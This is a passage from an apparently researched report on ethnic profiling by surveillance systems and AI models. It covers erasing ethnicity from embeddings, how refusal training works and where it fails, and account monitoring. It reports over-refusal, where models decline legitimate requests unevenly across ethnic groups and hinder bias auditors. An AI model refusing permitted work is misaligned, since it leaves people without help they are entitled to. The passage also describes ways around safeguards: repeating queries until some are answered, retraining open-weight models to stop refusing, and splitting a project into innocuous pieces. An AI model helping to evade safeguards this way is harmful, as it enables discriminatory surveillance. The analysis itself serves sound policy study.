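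These are the plaintiffs' accounts, but a judge has tested some of them. An ICE officer said he had not seen anyone try to show the agents Hussen's passport. Judge Eric Tostrud, a Trump appointee, rejected this because a video showed Hussen's employer holding up a copy in front of the windscreen. *Judge finds ‘compelling and troubling’ evidence of racial profiling by federal agents* (Nesterak, 2026) reports that Tostrud also found that agents had detained the Latino plaintiff, a worker at a Target shop, solely because of his race or ethnicity. The agents had left alone white people there who also shouted at them.

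In March 2026, Tostrud concluded from the testimony of 23 people that the plaintiffs had made a "clear showing" of a policy that allowed stops based on ethnicity or race without reasonable suspicion. The government called no witnesses at the hearing. It submitted statements that its training and policies followed the constitution, and argued that a few incidents among thousands of arrests did not prove a policy. Tostrud was not persuaded, even though the US Supreme Court had allowed similar stops to resume in Los Angeles six months earlier.

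The finding was preliminary and concerned the stops rather than the app, so the evidence that agents used Mobile Fortify as part of ethnic selection is less direct. Several witnesses described agents scanning or trying to scan their faces after a stop, but there are no published figures on the ethnicity of the people scanned in Minnesota. In the opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, the campaigners Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the app was integral to the operation, but they do not give such figures.

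The app makes it easier for agents to stop a stranger and look for a reason afterwards. An agent who had to establish someone's status by radio or at an office would have a practical reason to begin with a name or an address. DHS could reply that a quick scan lets citizens go sooner, which is true if agents release people once they are identified. Hussen spent well over an hour in custody. For much of that time, agents who had refused to look at his passport card demanded a scan.

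Tostrud refused to order the agents to stop, because the operation was winding down and the plaintiffs could not show that agents would soon detain them again. The ACLU of Minnesota has since asked the court to dismiss the case and filed claims with the government for its clients, which the law requires before they can sue for damages. According to Cox, ICE plans to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. Anderson (2026) reports in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some already have one.

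### Where a safeguard could act

The Dutch benefits model was the easiest of these systems to correct because nationality was an input that engineers could remove. The tax office stopped using it in the model in 2018. A regulator with access to the office's files could also establish that the model had used it. If officials had been shown why an application had a high score, they could have objected earlier. Milder repayment rules would have limited the damage when they did not object.

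The Marechaussee could just as easily delete a line from its profiles, but its officers can still see who is Black. Enforcing the court's ban on using race in the decision to stop someone therefore depends on supervisors checking whom officers stop.

Removing one rule from the Xinjiang platform would have achieved little, because officials with a quota to fill had dozens of others. A safeguard would have had to come earlier, by keeping petrol, phone and electricity records separate, or later, by requiring evidence of a crime before officials sent anyone to a camp. China's constitution already requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions.

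Mobile Fortify has no ethnicity field to delete, so a safeguard has to act before the agent scans anyone. DHS could limit scans to people whom agents have already stopped on recorded grounds other than ethnicity, and require agents to enter those grounds in the app before the camera opens. An agent could enter a false reason, as police officers did with Flock's licence-plate searches, but a court could then compare that entry with video of the stop. DHS could also delete the pictures of people who turn out to be citizens. Courts can prohibit the stops themselves, but only if they act in time. The Minnesota plaintiffs sued in mid-January, but the ruling came on 9 March, after the government had announced its withdrawal on 12 February.

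## Removing ethnic information from data and models

The Dutch tax office stopped using nationality in its benefits model by removing one input. An organisation can also decline to collect ethnic information, delete it from old records, or remove the ethnicity output from a product. The hardest option is to change a model, or the data it stores, so that nobody can work out ethnicity from the numbers inside.

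### Not collecting, deleting and withdrawing

If a national register has never recorded ethnicity, a card reader at a checkpoint cannot retrieve it, a thief cannot steal it, and a later government cannot order officials to look it up. This is the main argument for data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. However, nobody can use such a register to test for bias either.

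In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) call it naive to just leave a trait out of the data, because software can still infer the trait from other information, such as surnames and addresses.

Deleting an ethnicity field is less reliable than never recording ethnicity, because copies survive and people can use them to rebuild the field. Suppose the invented country deletes ethnicity from its 500,000 driving-licence records but keeps the drivers' face templates, the embeddings that a face recognition system stores to recognise people later. An official who still has an old list of 5,000 drivers' ethnicities can train an attribute classifier on those drivers' templates and use it to label the other 495,000.

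Such a classifier would probably work well. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ordinary face templates to sort people into four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The templates came from a network trained only to tell individuals apart. The best classifier averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy across the groups, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

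When a supplier disables an ethnicity output, as AxxonSoft did, its face recognition software still computes embeddings that contain ethnic information. A customer can recover the labels with access to the embeddings, some labelled faces and someone who can train a small classifier. Disabling the output would therefore stop most shop managers from selecting people by ethnicity, but it would not stop an interior ministry.

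### Training against a second model

Adversarial training is meant to keep ethnic information out of embeddings from the start. Developers train two models together. The first turns its input into an embedding and uses it for a task, such as classifying a message as happy or sad. The second is trained to predict the writer's ethnicity from the embedding alone. As the second model improves, the training process adjusts the first to make ethnicity harder to predict.

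A model's loss is a number that grows as its answers get worse. The second model minimises its own loss, L_ethnicity, while the first minimises

L_task − λ × L_ethnicity.

Because of the minus sign, the first model's score improves when the second model does worse, and the weight λ sets how much this counts relative to the task. Suppose λ is 1. A version of the first model with a task loss of 0.50 that leaves the second model with a loss of 0.40 scores 0.10. A version with a slightly worse task loss of 0.55 that raises the second model's loss to 0.69, the loss from guessing evenly between two groups, scores −0.14. Training favours this version because its score is lower.

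Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets, with equal numbers from two groups that stood in for Black and white Americans. Without adversarial training, a classifier identified the group from the embeddings 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With it, the second model identified the group only 49.0 per cent of the time, which suggested that the ethnic information had been removed. The researchers then froze the first model and trained a new classifier on its embeddings, which identified the group 56.0 per cent of the time, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the main task, judging sentiment, from 67.4 to 64.7 per cent.

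The first model had learned to defeat only the second model it was trained against, and some of the information remained in a form that the second model no longer used. The problem persists. Öztürk and colleagues built a version of their own system in which the second model guessed gender correctly at most 51.8 per cent of the time, but a classifier trained afterwards was right at least 62.2 per cent of the time. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that even logistic regression, a very simple classifier, recovered much of the information that adversarial training should have suppressed. A developer's report that the second model ended up doing no better than chance is therefore poor evidence that information about the trait has been removed.

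Results can look better in medicine. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to embeddings of lung scans. The accuracy of sex prediction fell from 99.4 to 64.7 per cent, while the accuracy of predicting cancer within a year stayed at 98.6 per cent. But they tested for leftover information only with linear models, which are the easiest to defeat. They did not test race, although other researchers' models have predicted it from X-rays.

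### Linear concept erasure

A different approach leaves the model unchanged and edits its embeddings afterwards, using a formula with a mathematical guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method, which protects against linear classifiers. These base their answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding:

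E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i,

where X is the embedding, Z is the person's group and E means the average. The proof shows that a linear classifier's average loss can never be lower than it would be if everyone had their own group's average embedding. When those averages are identical, the classifier has nothing to work with.

To make the averages equal, LEACE first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions correlated with group membership (only one if there are two groups) and reverses the rescaling. This changes the embeddings less than any other edit of this kind that gives the guarantee.

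Two groups can have the same average embedding and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Half of the northerners have (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half of everyone else have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained in the usual way will give everybody the same probability of being a northerner. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every northerner and −1 for everyone else, and a small neural network can learn that rule. Even a carefully placed straight line would label three quarters of these people correctly, which is possible because the guarantee covers average loss, not the number of correct labels.

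Real faces have patterns like this. When Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to face templates, it cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 65.1 to 48.0 per cent, slightly below chance. A neural network's accuracy on gender was 95.8 per cent before and 96.0 per cent after. For ethnicity, the best classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 89.5 per cent. Linear erasure gave the people in the database practically no protection against anyone who can train a neural network.

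*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits that matter to hospitals sharing embeddings instead of scans. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, and that data must be labelled with the sensitive trait. To remove ethnic information, an organisation must therefore first collect it, at least for a sample.

The permitted use can also give the trait away. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings for diagnosing a disease that affects 30 per cent of northerners and 10 per cent of other people. Someone who knows only the diagnoses can guess that patients with the disease are likelier to be northerners. Given a random northerner and a random other patient, this guess ranks them correctly with probability

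½ + (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.60,

counting ties as half, compared with 0.50 by chance. No eraser can prevent this while the embeddings still reveal the diagnosis. He and colleagues also proved that when a trait and a diagnosis are related, an eraser like LEACE must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the trait partly readable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own medical test concerned chest tubes, not ethnicity.

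### Non-linear erasure

Hiding a trait from every kind of classifier is much harder. In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, by Saillenfest and Lemberger, still described this as largely an open problem. Two methods published in 2026 have come closer to solving it.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested their method, Obliviator, on tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used. Obliviator measures any statistical dependence between the embedding and the trait, including the kind in the multiplication example, and reduces it in small steps. The best earlier method left race recoverable at 12 or 13 percentage points above chance, depending on the main task. Obliviator brought recovery close to chance with little loss on the main task, provided that the researchers had labels for that task. The loss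 grew when one group had written most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones.

Erasure reduced accuracy more on other data. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods for hiding gender in short professional biographies while trying to preserve the person's profession, one of 28. When gender could be predicted only at close to chance, profession could still be predicted with 56 to 61 per cent accuracy after erasure with Obliviator, and about 74 per cent with their own method.

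Simai and colleagues also proved that their method can give complete protection, but only under ideal conditions, which training on limited data may never reach. One condition is that everything else worth keeping in the data is unrelated to the trait. Ethnicity rarely meets this condition, because language, religion and home district are often related to ethnicity and may be useful for the main task. In a simulation, small departures from the condition did little damage. The race labels in the tweet data are guesses based largely on dialect, so the tweet results show that a method can hide dialect in short messages, but not that it can hide ethnicity. Simai and colleagues warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

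### Face templates that hide ethnicity

A phone or border gate does not need ethnic information to check whether a person matches a stored template. Öztürk and colleagues' method, TEMPER, converts each template into a shorter one that should still allow the match. It first applies a standard compression that keeps the main differences between faces. It then trains the conversion against a second model that predicts ethnicity, rewarding the conversion for making those predictions as uncertain as possible. Another term in the training objective keeps two pictures of the same person about as similar as before. Without this term, the conversion could make ethnicity unpredictable by giving everyone the same template.

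The researchers trained the method on one collection of faces and tested it on others. To measure how much ethnic information remained, they trained four types of classifier on the finished templates and reported the best result. The table shows how many genuine matches the system still found when it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 comparisons between different people.

| Templates | Ethnicity recovered (chance 25%) | Genuine matches found |
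|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| TEMPER, mild | at most 40% | 95.0% |
| TEMPER, stronger | at most 30% | 89.1% |
| TEMPER, strongest | at most 27.5% | 79.6% |

The mild setting reduces accuracy only slightly. At the strongest setting, a gate that checks 1,000 genuine travellers would reject 204 of them instead of 24, which few airports would accept. Earlier methods did much worse, recognising at most 20.8 per cent of genuine matches at the same level of protection.

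Removing ethnic information from templates unavoidably reduces recognition accuracy to some extent, because each person in these tests has one ethnic label, so a template that identified everyone perfectly would also reveal their ethnicity. For the same reason, altered templates protect only people whose ethnicity the attacker does not already know. An authority with a register that lists ethnicity can match a new template to a person in the register and look up their ethnicity.

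The attacker's training data also matters. When Öztürk and colleagues trained classifiers on faces from the same collection as the test faces, recovery at the mild setting rose from 36.2 to 53.4 per cent. Recovery at the two most protective settings they tried was 28.7 and 30.0 per cent. A police force with its own cameras and labelled photographs would have this advantage.

Altering the templates made the system's errors less biased. Before the change, the system produced false matches about five times as often for Asian faces as for Caucasian ones. At the mild setting, it produced them about 1.6 times as often.

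Encrypting face templates can hide ethnicity with almost no loss of identification accuracy. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) shortened and scrambled templates and used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare encrypted data without decrypting it. On photographs of 597 people in four ethnic groups, the accuracy of inferring ethnicity fell from 91.97 to 24.00 per cent, about what guessing would give. Correct identification fell from 85.06 to 84.28 per cent. Comparison took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds without the shortening.

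This protection depends on who holds the encryption key. Without encryption, the shortened and scrambled templates still revealed ethnicity 87.7 per cent of the time, so an operator with the key could decrypt them and classify people by ethnicity much as before. The method suits a database whose owner does not trust the company running its servers, or one where an independent body keeps the key.

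Templates from other parts of the body may need separate solutions. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested four removal methods on voice, gait, eye movement and typing. The tests covered traits such as gender and age, but not ethnicity. One method cut gender recovery from a voice model from 86.1 to 52.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and barely affected the model's ability to recognise speakers. On one typing model, the same method raised gender recovery from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent. A supplier therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

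### Who has to want the safeguard

All these measures depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the system, and better erasure methods will not change that. The commander at the invented checkpoint has no reason to install TEMPER. If an earlier government installed it, the commander can go back to the original face recognition network or attach an ethnic classifier directly to the camera. Altering the templates also leaves the photographs unchanged, and a vision-language model can infer ethnicity from a photograph alone.

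Erasure is more useful against people who obtain the data but do not control the system that produced it. A hospital that shares embeddings of its scans with a research partner can keep the scans and edit the embeddings to remove ethnic information before sending them. The partner cannot undo the edit by retraining the hospital's model, though it may have labelled data from its own patients that it could use to train a classifier.

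Altering templates can also make it harder to pick out an ethnic group from stolen data, provided the thieves did not take the photographs too. Suppose they copy the templates of 100,000 people, 1,000 of them northerners, and use a classifier built from other data. With ordinary templates, its precision might be about 15 per cent, as in the earlier camera example, where the group also made up 1 per cent of the people. With well-altered templates, it might detect 30 per cent of the northerners and wrongly flag 25 per cent of everyone else. Only 300 of its 25,050 flags would then be correct, a precision of 1.2 per cent, which is hardly better than the 1 per cent expected from picking people at random.

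For products sold to many customers, the simplest measure, removing the ethnicity output, may do the most good. The supplier removes it for every buyer who installs the update, and most buyers will never build a replacement. A determined police force can still build one, but it will have to find engineers and labelled faces, and it can no longer say that the function came with the software.

Deleting data is also harder to reverse than switching a function off, because a later update can restore a disabled output in minutes. If an agency destroys its ethnic labels and the photographs it no longer needs, including the backups, its successors will have to collect them again. An agency worried about what its successors might do should delete what it can before spending money on altering the rest.

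## What general-purpose AI models refuse, and what refusals cannot stop

Even if an agency deletes its ethnic labels and removes ethnicity from its face templates, a clerk with a photograph can still ask a general-purpose AI model what ethnicity the person is. The model often refuses. Like a query filter in a video product, this refusal takes effect when someone asks, whether or not the clerk's employer wants it to.

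### From a written rule to a refusal

To train a model to refuse certain requests, the developer first writes down what it should decline, such as guessing a stranger's ethnicity from a photograph, and what it should still do, such as describing the stranger's coat. Staff or contractors then write sample requests with good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. The samples need to include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, or the model may learn to decline every request about a picture with a face in it.

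Ratings refine this behaviour. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare two answers to the same request and choose the one that fits the rules better. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

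Suppose someone uploads a man's passport photograph and asks for his ethnicity. If the reward model scores a polite refusal at 2 and the answer "northerner" at 0, it predicts that raters would prefer the refusal 88 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

This training makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee it. The model keeps whatever it has learned about faces, and its output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a label the next.

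Developers can add separate classifiers that check the request before the model answers it or the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions "real-time safeguards" that may block some outputs, and says that a block does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule. A classifier that a company runs on its own servers cannot block requests to, or answers from, a copy of the model running elsewhere.

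### What three companies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. The clause does not mention race, but it is hard to read it as excluding race. Anthropic's policy names race. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule about inferring race.

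| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring race from biometric data | Bans inferring sensitive attributes | Bans biometric categorisation systems that infer race | Has no specific rule, but bans using biometrics without legally required consent |
| Surveillance | Bans real-time remote biometric identification in public, and unauthorised monitoring of private information | Bans tracking people without consent, and building tools for prohibited surveillance | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
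| Discrimination | Has no rule that names it, but bans interfering with human rights | Bans discriminatory practices based on race, ethnicity, religion, caste and other traits | Bans hatred and hate speech |
| Police work | Requires the company's approval | Bans making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest or detain | Has no specific rule |
| Exceptions | Approved partners, case by case | Contracts with some governments | Education, science, art, or substantial public benefit |

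Google's rule on biometrics depends on local law, so it would not restrain a police force whose national law lets it photograph anyone without consent, though the rule against tracking people might. An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited content with unfair or adverse impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive or protected characteristics. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company said that the rewording introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Google may therefore still act against ethnic selection, but a regulator or a worried employee can no longer cite a sentence in the policy that forbids it.

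Anthropic's rule on biometric categorisation does not cover surnames, because a name is not biometric data. Using Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort a list of tenants by surname would still break the company's policy if the purpose was to discriminate against the tenants or track them, but perhaps not if it was to check whether a landlord discriminated. OpenAI's wording is broader because it also covers classifying people by "personal traits".

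None of the three policies clearly permits the invented transport ministry to count how often its officers stop northerners. Anthropic allows aggregated analysis except for purposes that the same section prohibits, which include inferring race from faces. OpenAI says that customers may "never" use its services to infer sensitive attributes, but later says that it can grant exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it does not list. The ministry and the commander would both have to ask for permission, and the companies would have to judge which of them to believe.

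### The 2026 image-editing study

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested how two commercial models responded to requests to change a person's apparent ethnicity and sexual orientation. The researchers asked the models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces, 334 from each of three collections, so that each person looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight. They tried each of the eight requests per face up to five times. They used artificial faces because real people had not consented to such changes.

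The OpenAI model, gpt-image-1-mini, refused 17, 24 or 30 per cent of the requests, depending on which collection the faces came from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 5 of its 8,016 requests. Requests that included the word "gay" were refused more often than those with "straight", and requests for Asian or Hispanic faces more often than those for Black or White ones. The OpenAI model sometimes refused a request on one try and carried it out on another. Every request combined an ethnic group with a sexual orientation, so the overall rates do not show how often the models would have refused to change ethnicity alone.

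The researchers then showed the models 150 of the faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently declined, usually explaining that nobody can tell from a photograph. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused about nine times in ten. Yet both had drawn "gay" and "straight" versions of the same faces, and a classifier could tell these versions apart with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy. Datta and colleagues warn that refusals can become a "fig leaf" for stereotypes that remain in the models.

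The study does not measure ethnic screening, because the user stated the ethnicity in every request instead of asking the model to infer it. A model could agree to every edit but refuse to label people's ethnicity in photographs, or the reverse.

### Tests that ask for an ethnic label

*MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests for models that handle pictures, includes one in which researchers asked each model for the age and ethnicity of the person in each of 435 selfies and identity photographs. The photographs showed 29 people whose ethnicity the researchers knew. The table gives some of the ethnicity results as percentages of all the photographs.

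| Model | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-8B | 0 | 58 |
| GPT-4V | 7 | 83 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 20 | 59 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 28 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 |
| Claude | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 100 | 0 |

These models are now old, and 29 people are too few for fine comparisons, but a gap between 0 and 100 per cent is clear even in a small sample. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4V in 2023, it said it had trained the model to decline requests to infer traits such as race from pictures of people. In this test the model refused only 7 per cent of requests, and its answers were usually right. Its successor, GPT-4o, refused every request. Gemini refused most requests although Google's rules do not mention inferring race, so a company's published policy is a poor guide to what its model will do.

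Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.2 refused as consistently as Claude, but many small open-weight models answer. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas checked the cases where one of the small models they tested scored close to zero for some group, they found that it had given the wrong label rather than no label.

Refusals also depend on the type of data. *The Model Hears You* (2025) reports that GPT-4o refused every plain request to infer a speaker's ethnicity from a recording, but that this protection was easy to weaken. Names seem to get less protection than faces, since the language models in Dasanaike's study labelled too many voters correctly to have declined most of the requests.

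*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examined the names that models leave out by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The researchers counted a name as unlabelled if the model refused, answered "Unknown" or chose a category outside the four they were scoring. They multiplied the share of names that a model labelled by its accuracy on those names. For example, a model that labels 80 per cent of the names and gets 90 per cent of those right has correctly labelled 72 per cent of the whole list. Instructions that led to fewer refusals also led to less accurate labels, so the models would probably have mislabelled some of the names they refused.

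Refusals can also hide an ability that the model still has. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could link scattered pictures and documents to the same invented person. The test covers identifying people rather than ethnic screening, but it distinguishes refusal from inability. GPT-5 completed only 46 per cent of the tasks and appeared to be one of the safer models. However, it had refused nearly half of the tasks, and it was right on 91 per cent of the rest. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with similar ability, refused about 1 per cent.

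In the same study, refusal rates varied between languages. GPT-5 refused 56 per cent of the tasks in Chinese and 43 per cent in English, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 28 per cent in Chinese and 8 per cent in English. A developer who tests refusals only in English cannot tell how well those refusals protect people in Xinjiang or St Petersburg.

### Requests to plan surveillance

An official may ask a model for a plan, a budget or some code without ever asking it to label anyone. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests about political repression and other large-scale abuses, some of them based on historical cases such as apartheid and the Stasi. The table shows, for two categories, the percentage of requests for which a classifier judged that the model had provided the harmful help.

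| Model | Surveillance | Human rights violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 22 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 28 |

The first three models are commercial and the other five are open-weight. The open-weight models are also small, so the gap may partly reflect how much work their developers put into safety training, not just the publication of the weights. Every model gave harmful help more often with surveillance than with other human rights violations. One likely reason is that surveillance requests more closely resemble ordinary ones, such as monitoring a company network or installing cameras in a shop.

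Pandey and colleagues left out requests that could plausibly be innocent, so these results cover only the easy cases. Models probably help more often when an official describes the same project in neutral administrative language.

### The Uyghur travel-warning proposal

In October 2025, OpenAI described a request of this kind in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). A user probably connected to a Chinese government entity had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling, though the proposal did not define that class.

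The user asked for a general proposal, not for help building the system, so OpenAI says it cannot confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese government entity has used such a system. OpenAI banned the account but does not say whether ChatGPT refused the request or wrote the proposal, so the case is evidence about account monitoring, not refusals.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions the proposal again but says that Chinese government entities had requested it, dropping the earlier "likely" without explanation. The earlier wording is safer because OpenAI also said that what it had seen looked like individuals using ChatGPT, not an institution adopting it.

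Account monitoring examines what a user does over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full report that contained the case, says that much harmful activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or changing some code, which may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request by itself. A request to compare two lists is weak evidence of abuse, but the evidence is much stronger if the same user also drafts police reports and mentions Uyghurs.

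According to *Abuse monitoring*, Google's page for developers who use its Gemini models, the company keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 55 days, and authorised employees may review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic says it may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts. OpenAI says its safety teams use what they learn from banned accounts to improve detection and model behaviour, so a ban can lead to new refusals.

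A ban removes a user from only one service. OpenAI reports that a growing number of the users it banned had apparently used several companies' models. In 2025, it also found a Russian influence operation using its models again, a year after exposing it. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account can still write a proposal with another model or in a word processor, and the Uyghur proposal could have been written without AI.

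Monitoring for officials who target minorities reduces everyone else's privacy, because the company must examine their conversations too. It will sometimes flag the wrong person, who may need to provide personal documents to appeal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, some flagged users can keep their access by submitting an identity document and a selfie. A Uyghur exile flagged for asking Claude about police surveillance might well prefer losing the account to submitting either.

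### What refusals cannot stop

A model with a high refusal rate will still comply many times if a user sends enough requests. If a model refuses 95 per cent of requests to label a photograph, a user who submits 100,000 photographs still gets 5,000 labelled.

How useful those labels are to an authority depends on its purpose. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people photographed are northerners, and that refusals are equally likely for everyone. The 5,000 labelled photographs will include about 50 of the 1,000 northerners, and a model that detects 90 per cent of those 50 will find 45. That is too few for a complete register, but an authority that wants to frighten the minority can do so by arresting those 45 people.

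A model can also base a refusal only on what it sees, which is often one piece of a project. The same code for comparing two lists of names can serve a police watch list or an airline's loyalty scheme, and the person who asks for it may not know its purpose. Training the model to decline all such code would make it far less useful to programmers and would barely delay a police ministry that wanted the code.

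OpenAI described another case of partial help in its 2026 report. A user who was probably in China asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" on social media, analyse their videos and send risk notifications. The model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it. That is better than full help, but such a system also needs to store and manage its data.

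Most of these controls are ineffective for open-weight models. Whoever runs one can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and can leave out any separate classifier. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to ban. Llama 3.2's perfect score in the MMDT test therefore reflects Meta's training, which an agency with its own copy can undo. According to OpenAI, a Chinese strategy for covert online operations already emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally.

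Dedicated classifiers cannot refuse a request, because they can only return a label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared three tools on 1,832 artificial faces. FairFace and CLIP each gave the expected race for about 95 per cent of them, and DeepFace for 88 per cent. The test was easy, since it used four broad groups and left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories, which such tools often confuse. But anyone with modest technical skill can run these tools, so a police force that wants to sort faces has no particular reason to ask a chatbot.

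That study needed race labels to measure progress in stopping image generators from drawing groups of people who are all of one race. A user who uploads 1,832 faces and asks for the race of each could be doing the same work or testing a checkpoint camera. Neither the model nor a company that sees only the uploaded files can tell which.

### Cost, delay and evidence

Even so, refusals make ethnic selection harder, as does removing the ethnicity output from a product. Many landlords and local officials will give up if a free chatbot declines. A national police force will not give up, but it may need weeks and more people to set up a replacement, and any of those people might object or talk to a journalist.

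A request to a commercial model also leaves evidence, whether or not the model refuses. Outsiders know about the Uyghur travel-warning proposal only because its author used ChatGPT. If the author had used an open-weight model on an office computer, OpenAI would have had no record of the request. The evidence is useful only if the company looks for it and somebody acts before it is deleted. Google's retention period is 55 days, so a person who learns a year later why the police stopped them may find that no record of the request remains.

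Developers also lose little business when their models refuse to label people by ethnicity. Most people who upload a picture want help with a plant, a receipt or some homework, so a model that won't guess a stranger's race is still useful to nearly all of them. Refusing every request that mentions an ethnic group would lose developers more business.

### Refusing too much

A Uyghur exile asking for help with an article about police checkpoints will use many of the same words as an official planning them. So will a lawyer preparing a discrimination case or a teacher explaining the Rwandan identity cards. Training a model to avoid the subject would deny these people help without affecting a ministry that has its own software.

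Over-cautious models can also refuse more often for some groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) compared how often six models declined to answer questions about people in pictures. Four almost never declined. Qwen2-VL declined for 51 per cent of Asian faces but 35 per cent of Black ones, and Phi-3.5-Vision declined for 65 per cent of Asian faces but 49 per cent of Middle Eastern ones. A blind person who used either of these two models to learn who is in a family photograph would get less help if the family were Asian.

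Refusals can also depend on a written description. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models for a medical diagnosis from a scan or skin photograph that was not attached, and varied the description of the patient. The models should have declined, but how often they did so instead of inventing a diagnosis depended on the patient described. On a scale from 0 (no connection between the description and the refusals) to 1 (a complete connection), Claude scored 0.92 for skin conditions, though it declined every request about an MRI scan. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.21 and 0.40. Patients whose descriptions led to fewer refusals were worse off here, because they were more likely to get an invented diagnosis.

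Refusals also hinder researchers who test models for bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models often refused the questions in earlier bias tests, which made some well-guarded models impossible to assess reliably. Its own tests met no refusals because they used tasks that were not about the person pictured, such as writing a story. Comparing the results across groups can reveal stereotypes in a model's answers, but it does not help a researcher who needs to know the ethnicity of thousands of real people to check how a bank or a police force treats them.

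Such a researcher can get the wrong answer if a model refuses to label some names but not others. Suppose election officials reject 20 per cent of northerners' ballots and 10 per cent of everyone else's. An auditor uses a model to pick out northerners by name, but it declines to label the half with the most distinctive northern names. If officials rejected 28 per cent of that half's ballots and 12 per cent of the other half's, the auditor finds a rejection rate of only 12 per cent for northerners. The gap appears to be 2 percentage points instead of 10, and the officials may escape further questions.

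A developer can reduce this harm by treating known auditors differently from anonymous users. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life science researchers apply for access with adjusted safeguards. In a similar programme for discrimination research, the developer could ask who will hold the labels, require the researcher to publish only totals, and set a date for deleting the individual records. The transport ministry could accept those terms, but the commander could not because a red light in the booth requires a label for each driver.

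## Finding ethnic selection in logs and outcomes

Refusals and query filters act before a search. An auditor has four ways to check afterwards whether officials selected people by ethnicity: reading the logs of officials' requests, comparing the people they selected with a benchmark, checking how often searches of each group found anything, or running pairs of cases that differ only in ethnicity.

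### Searches that named Roma

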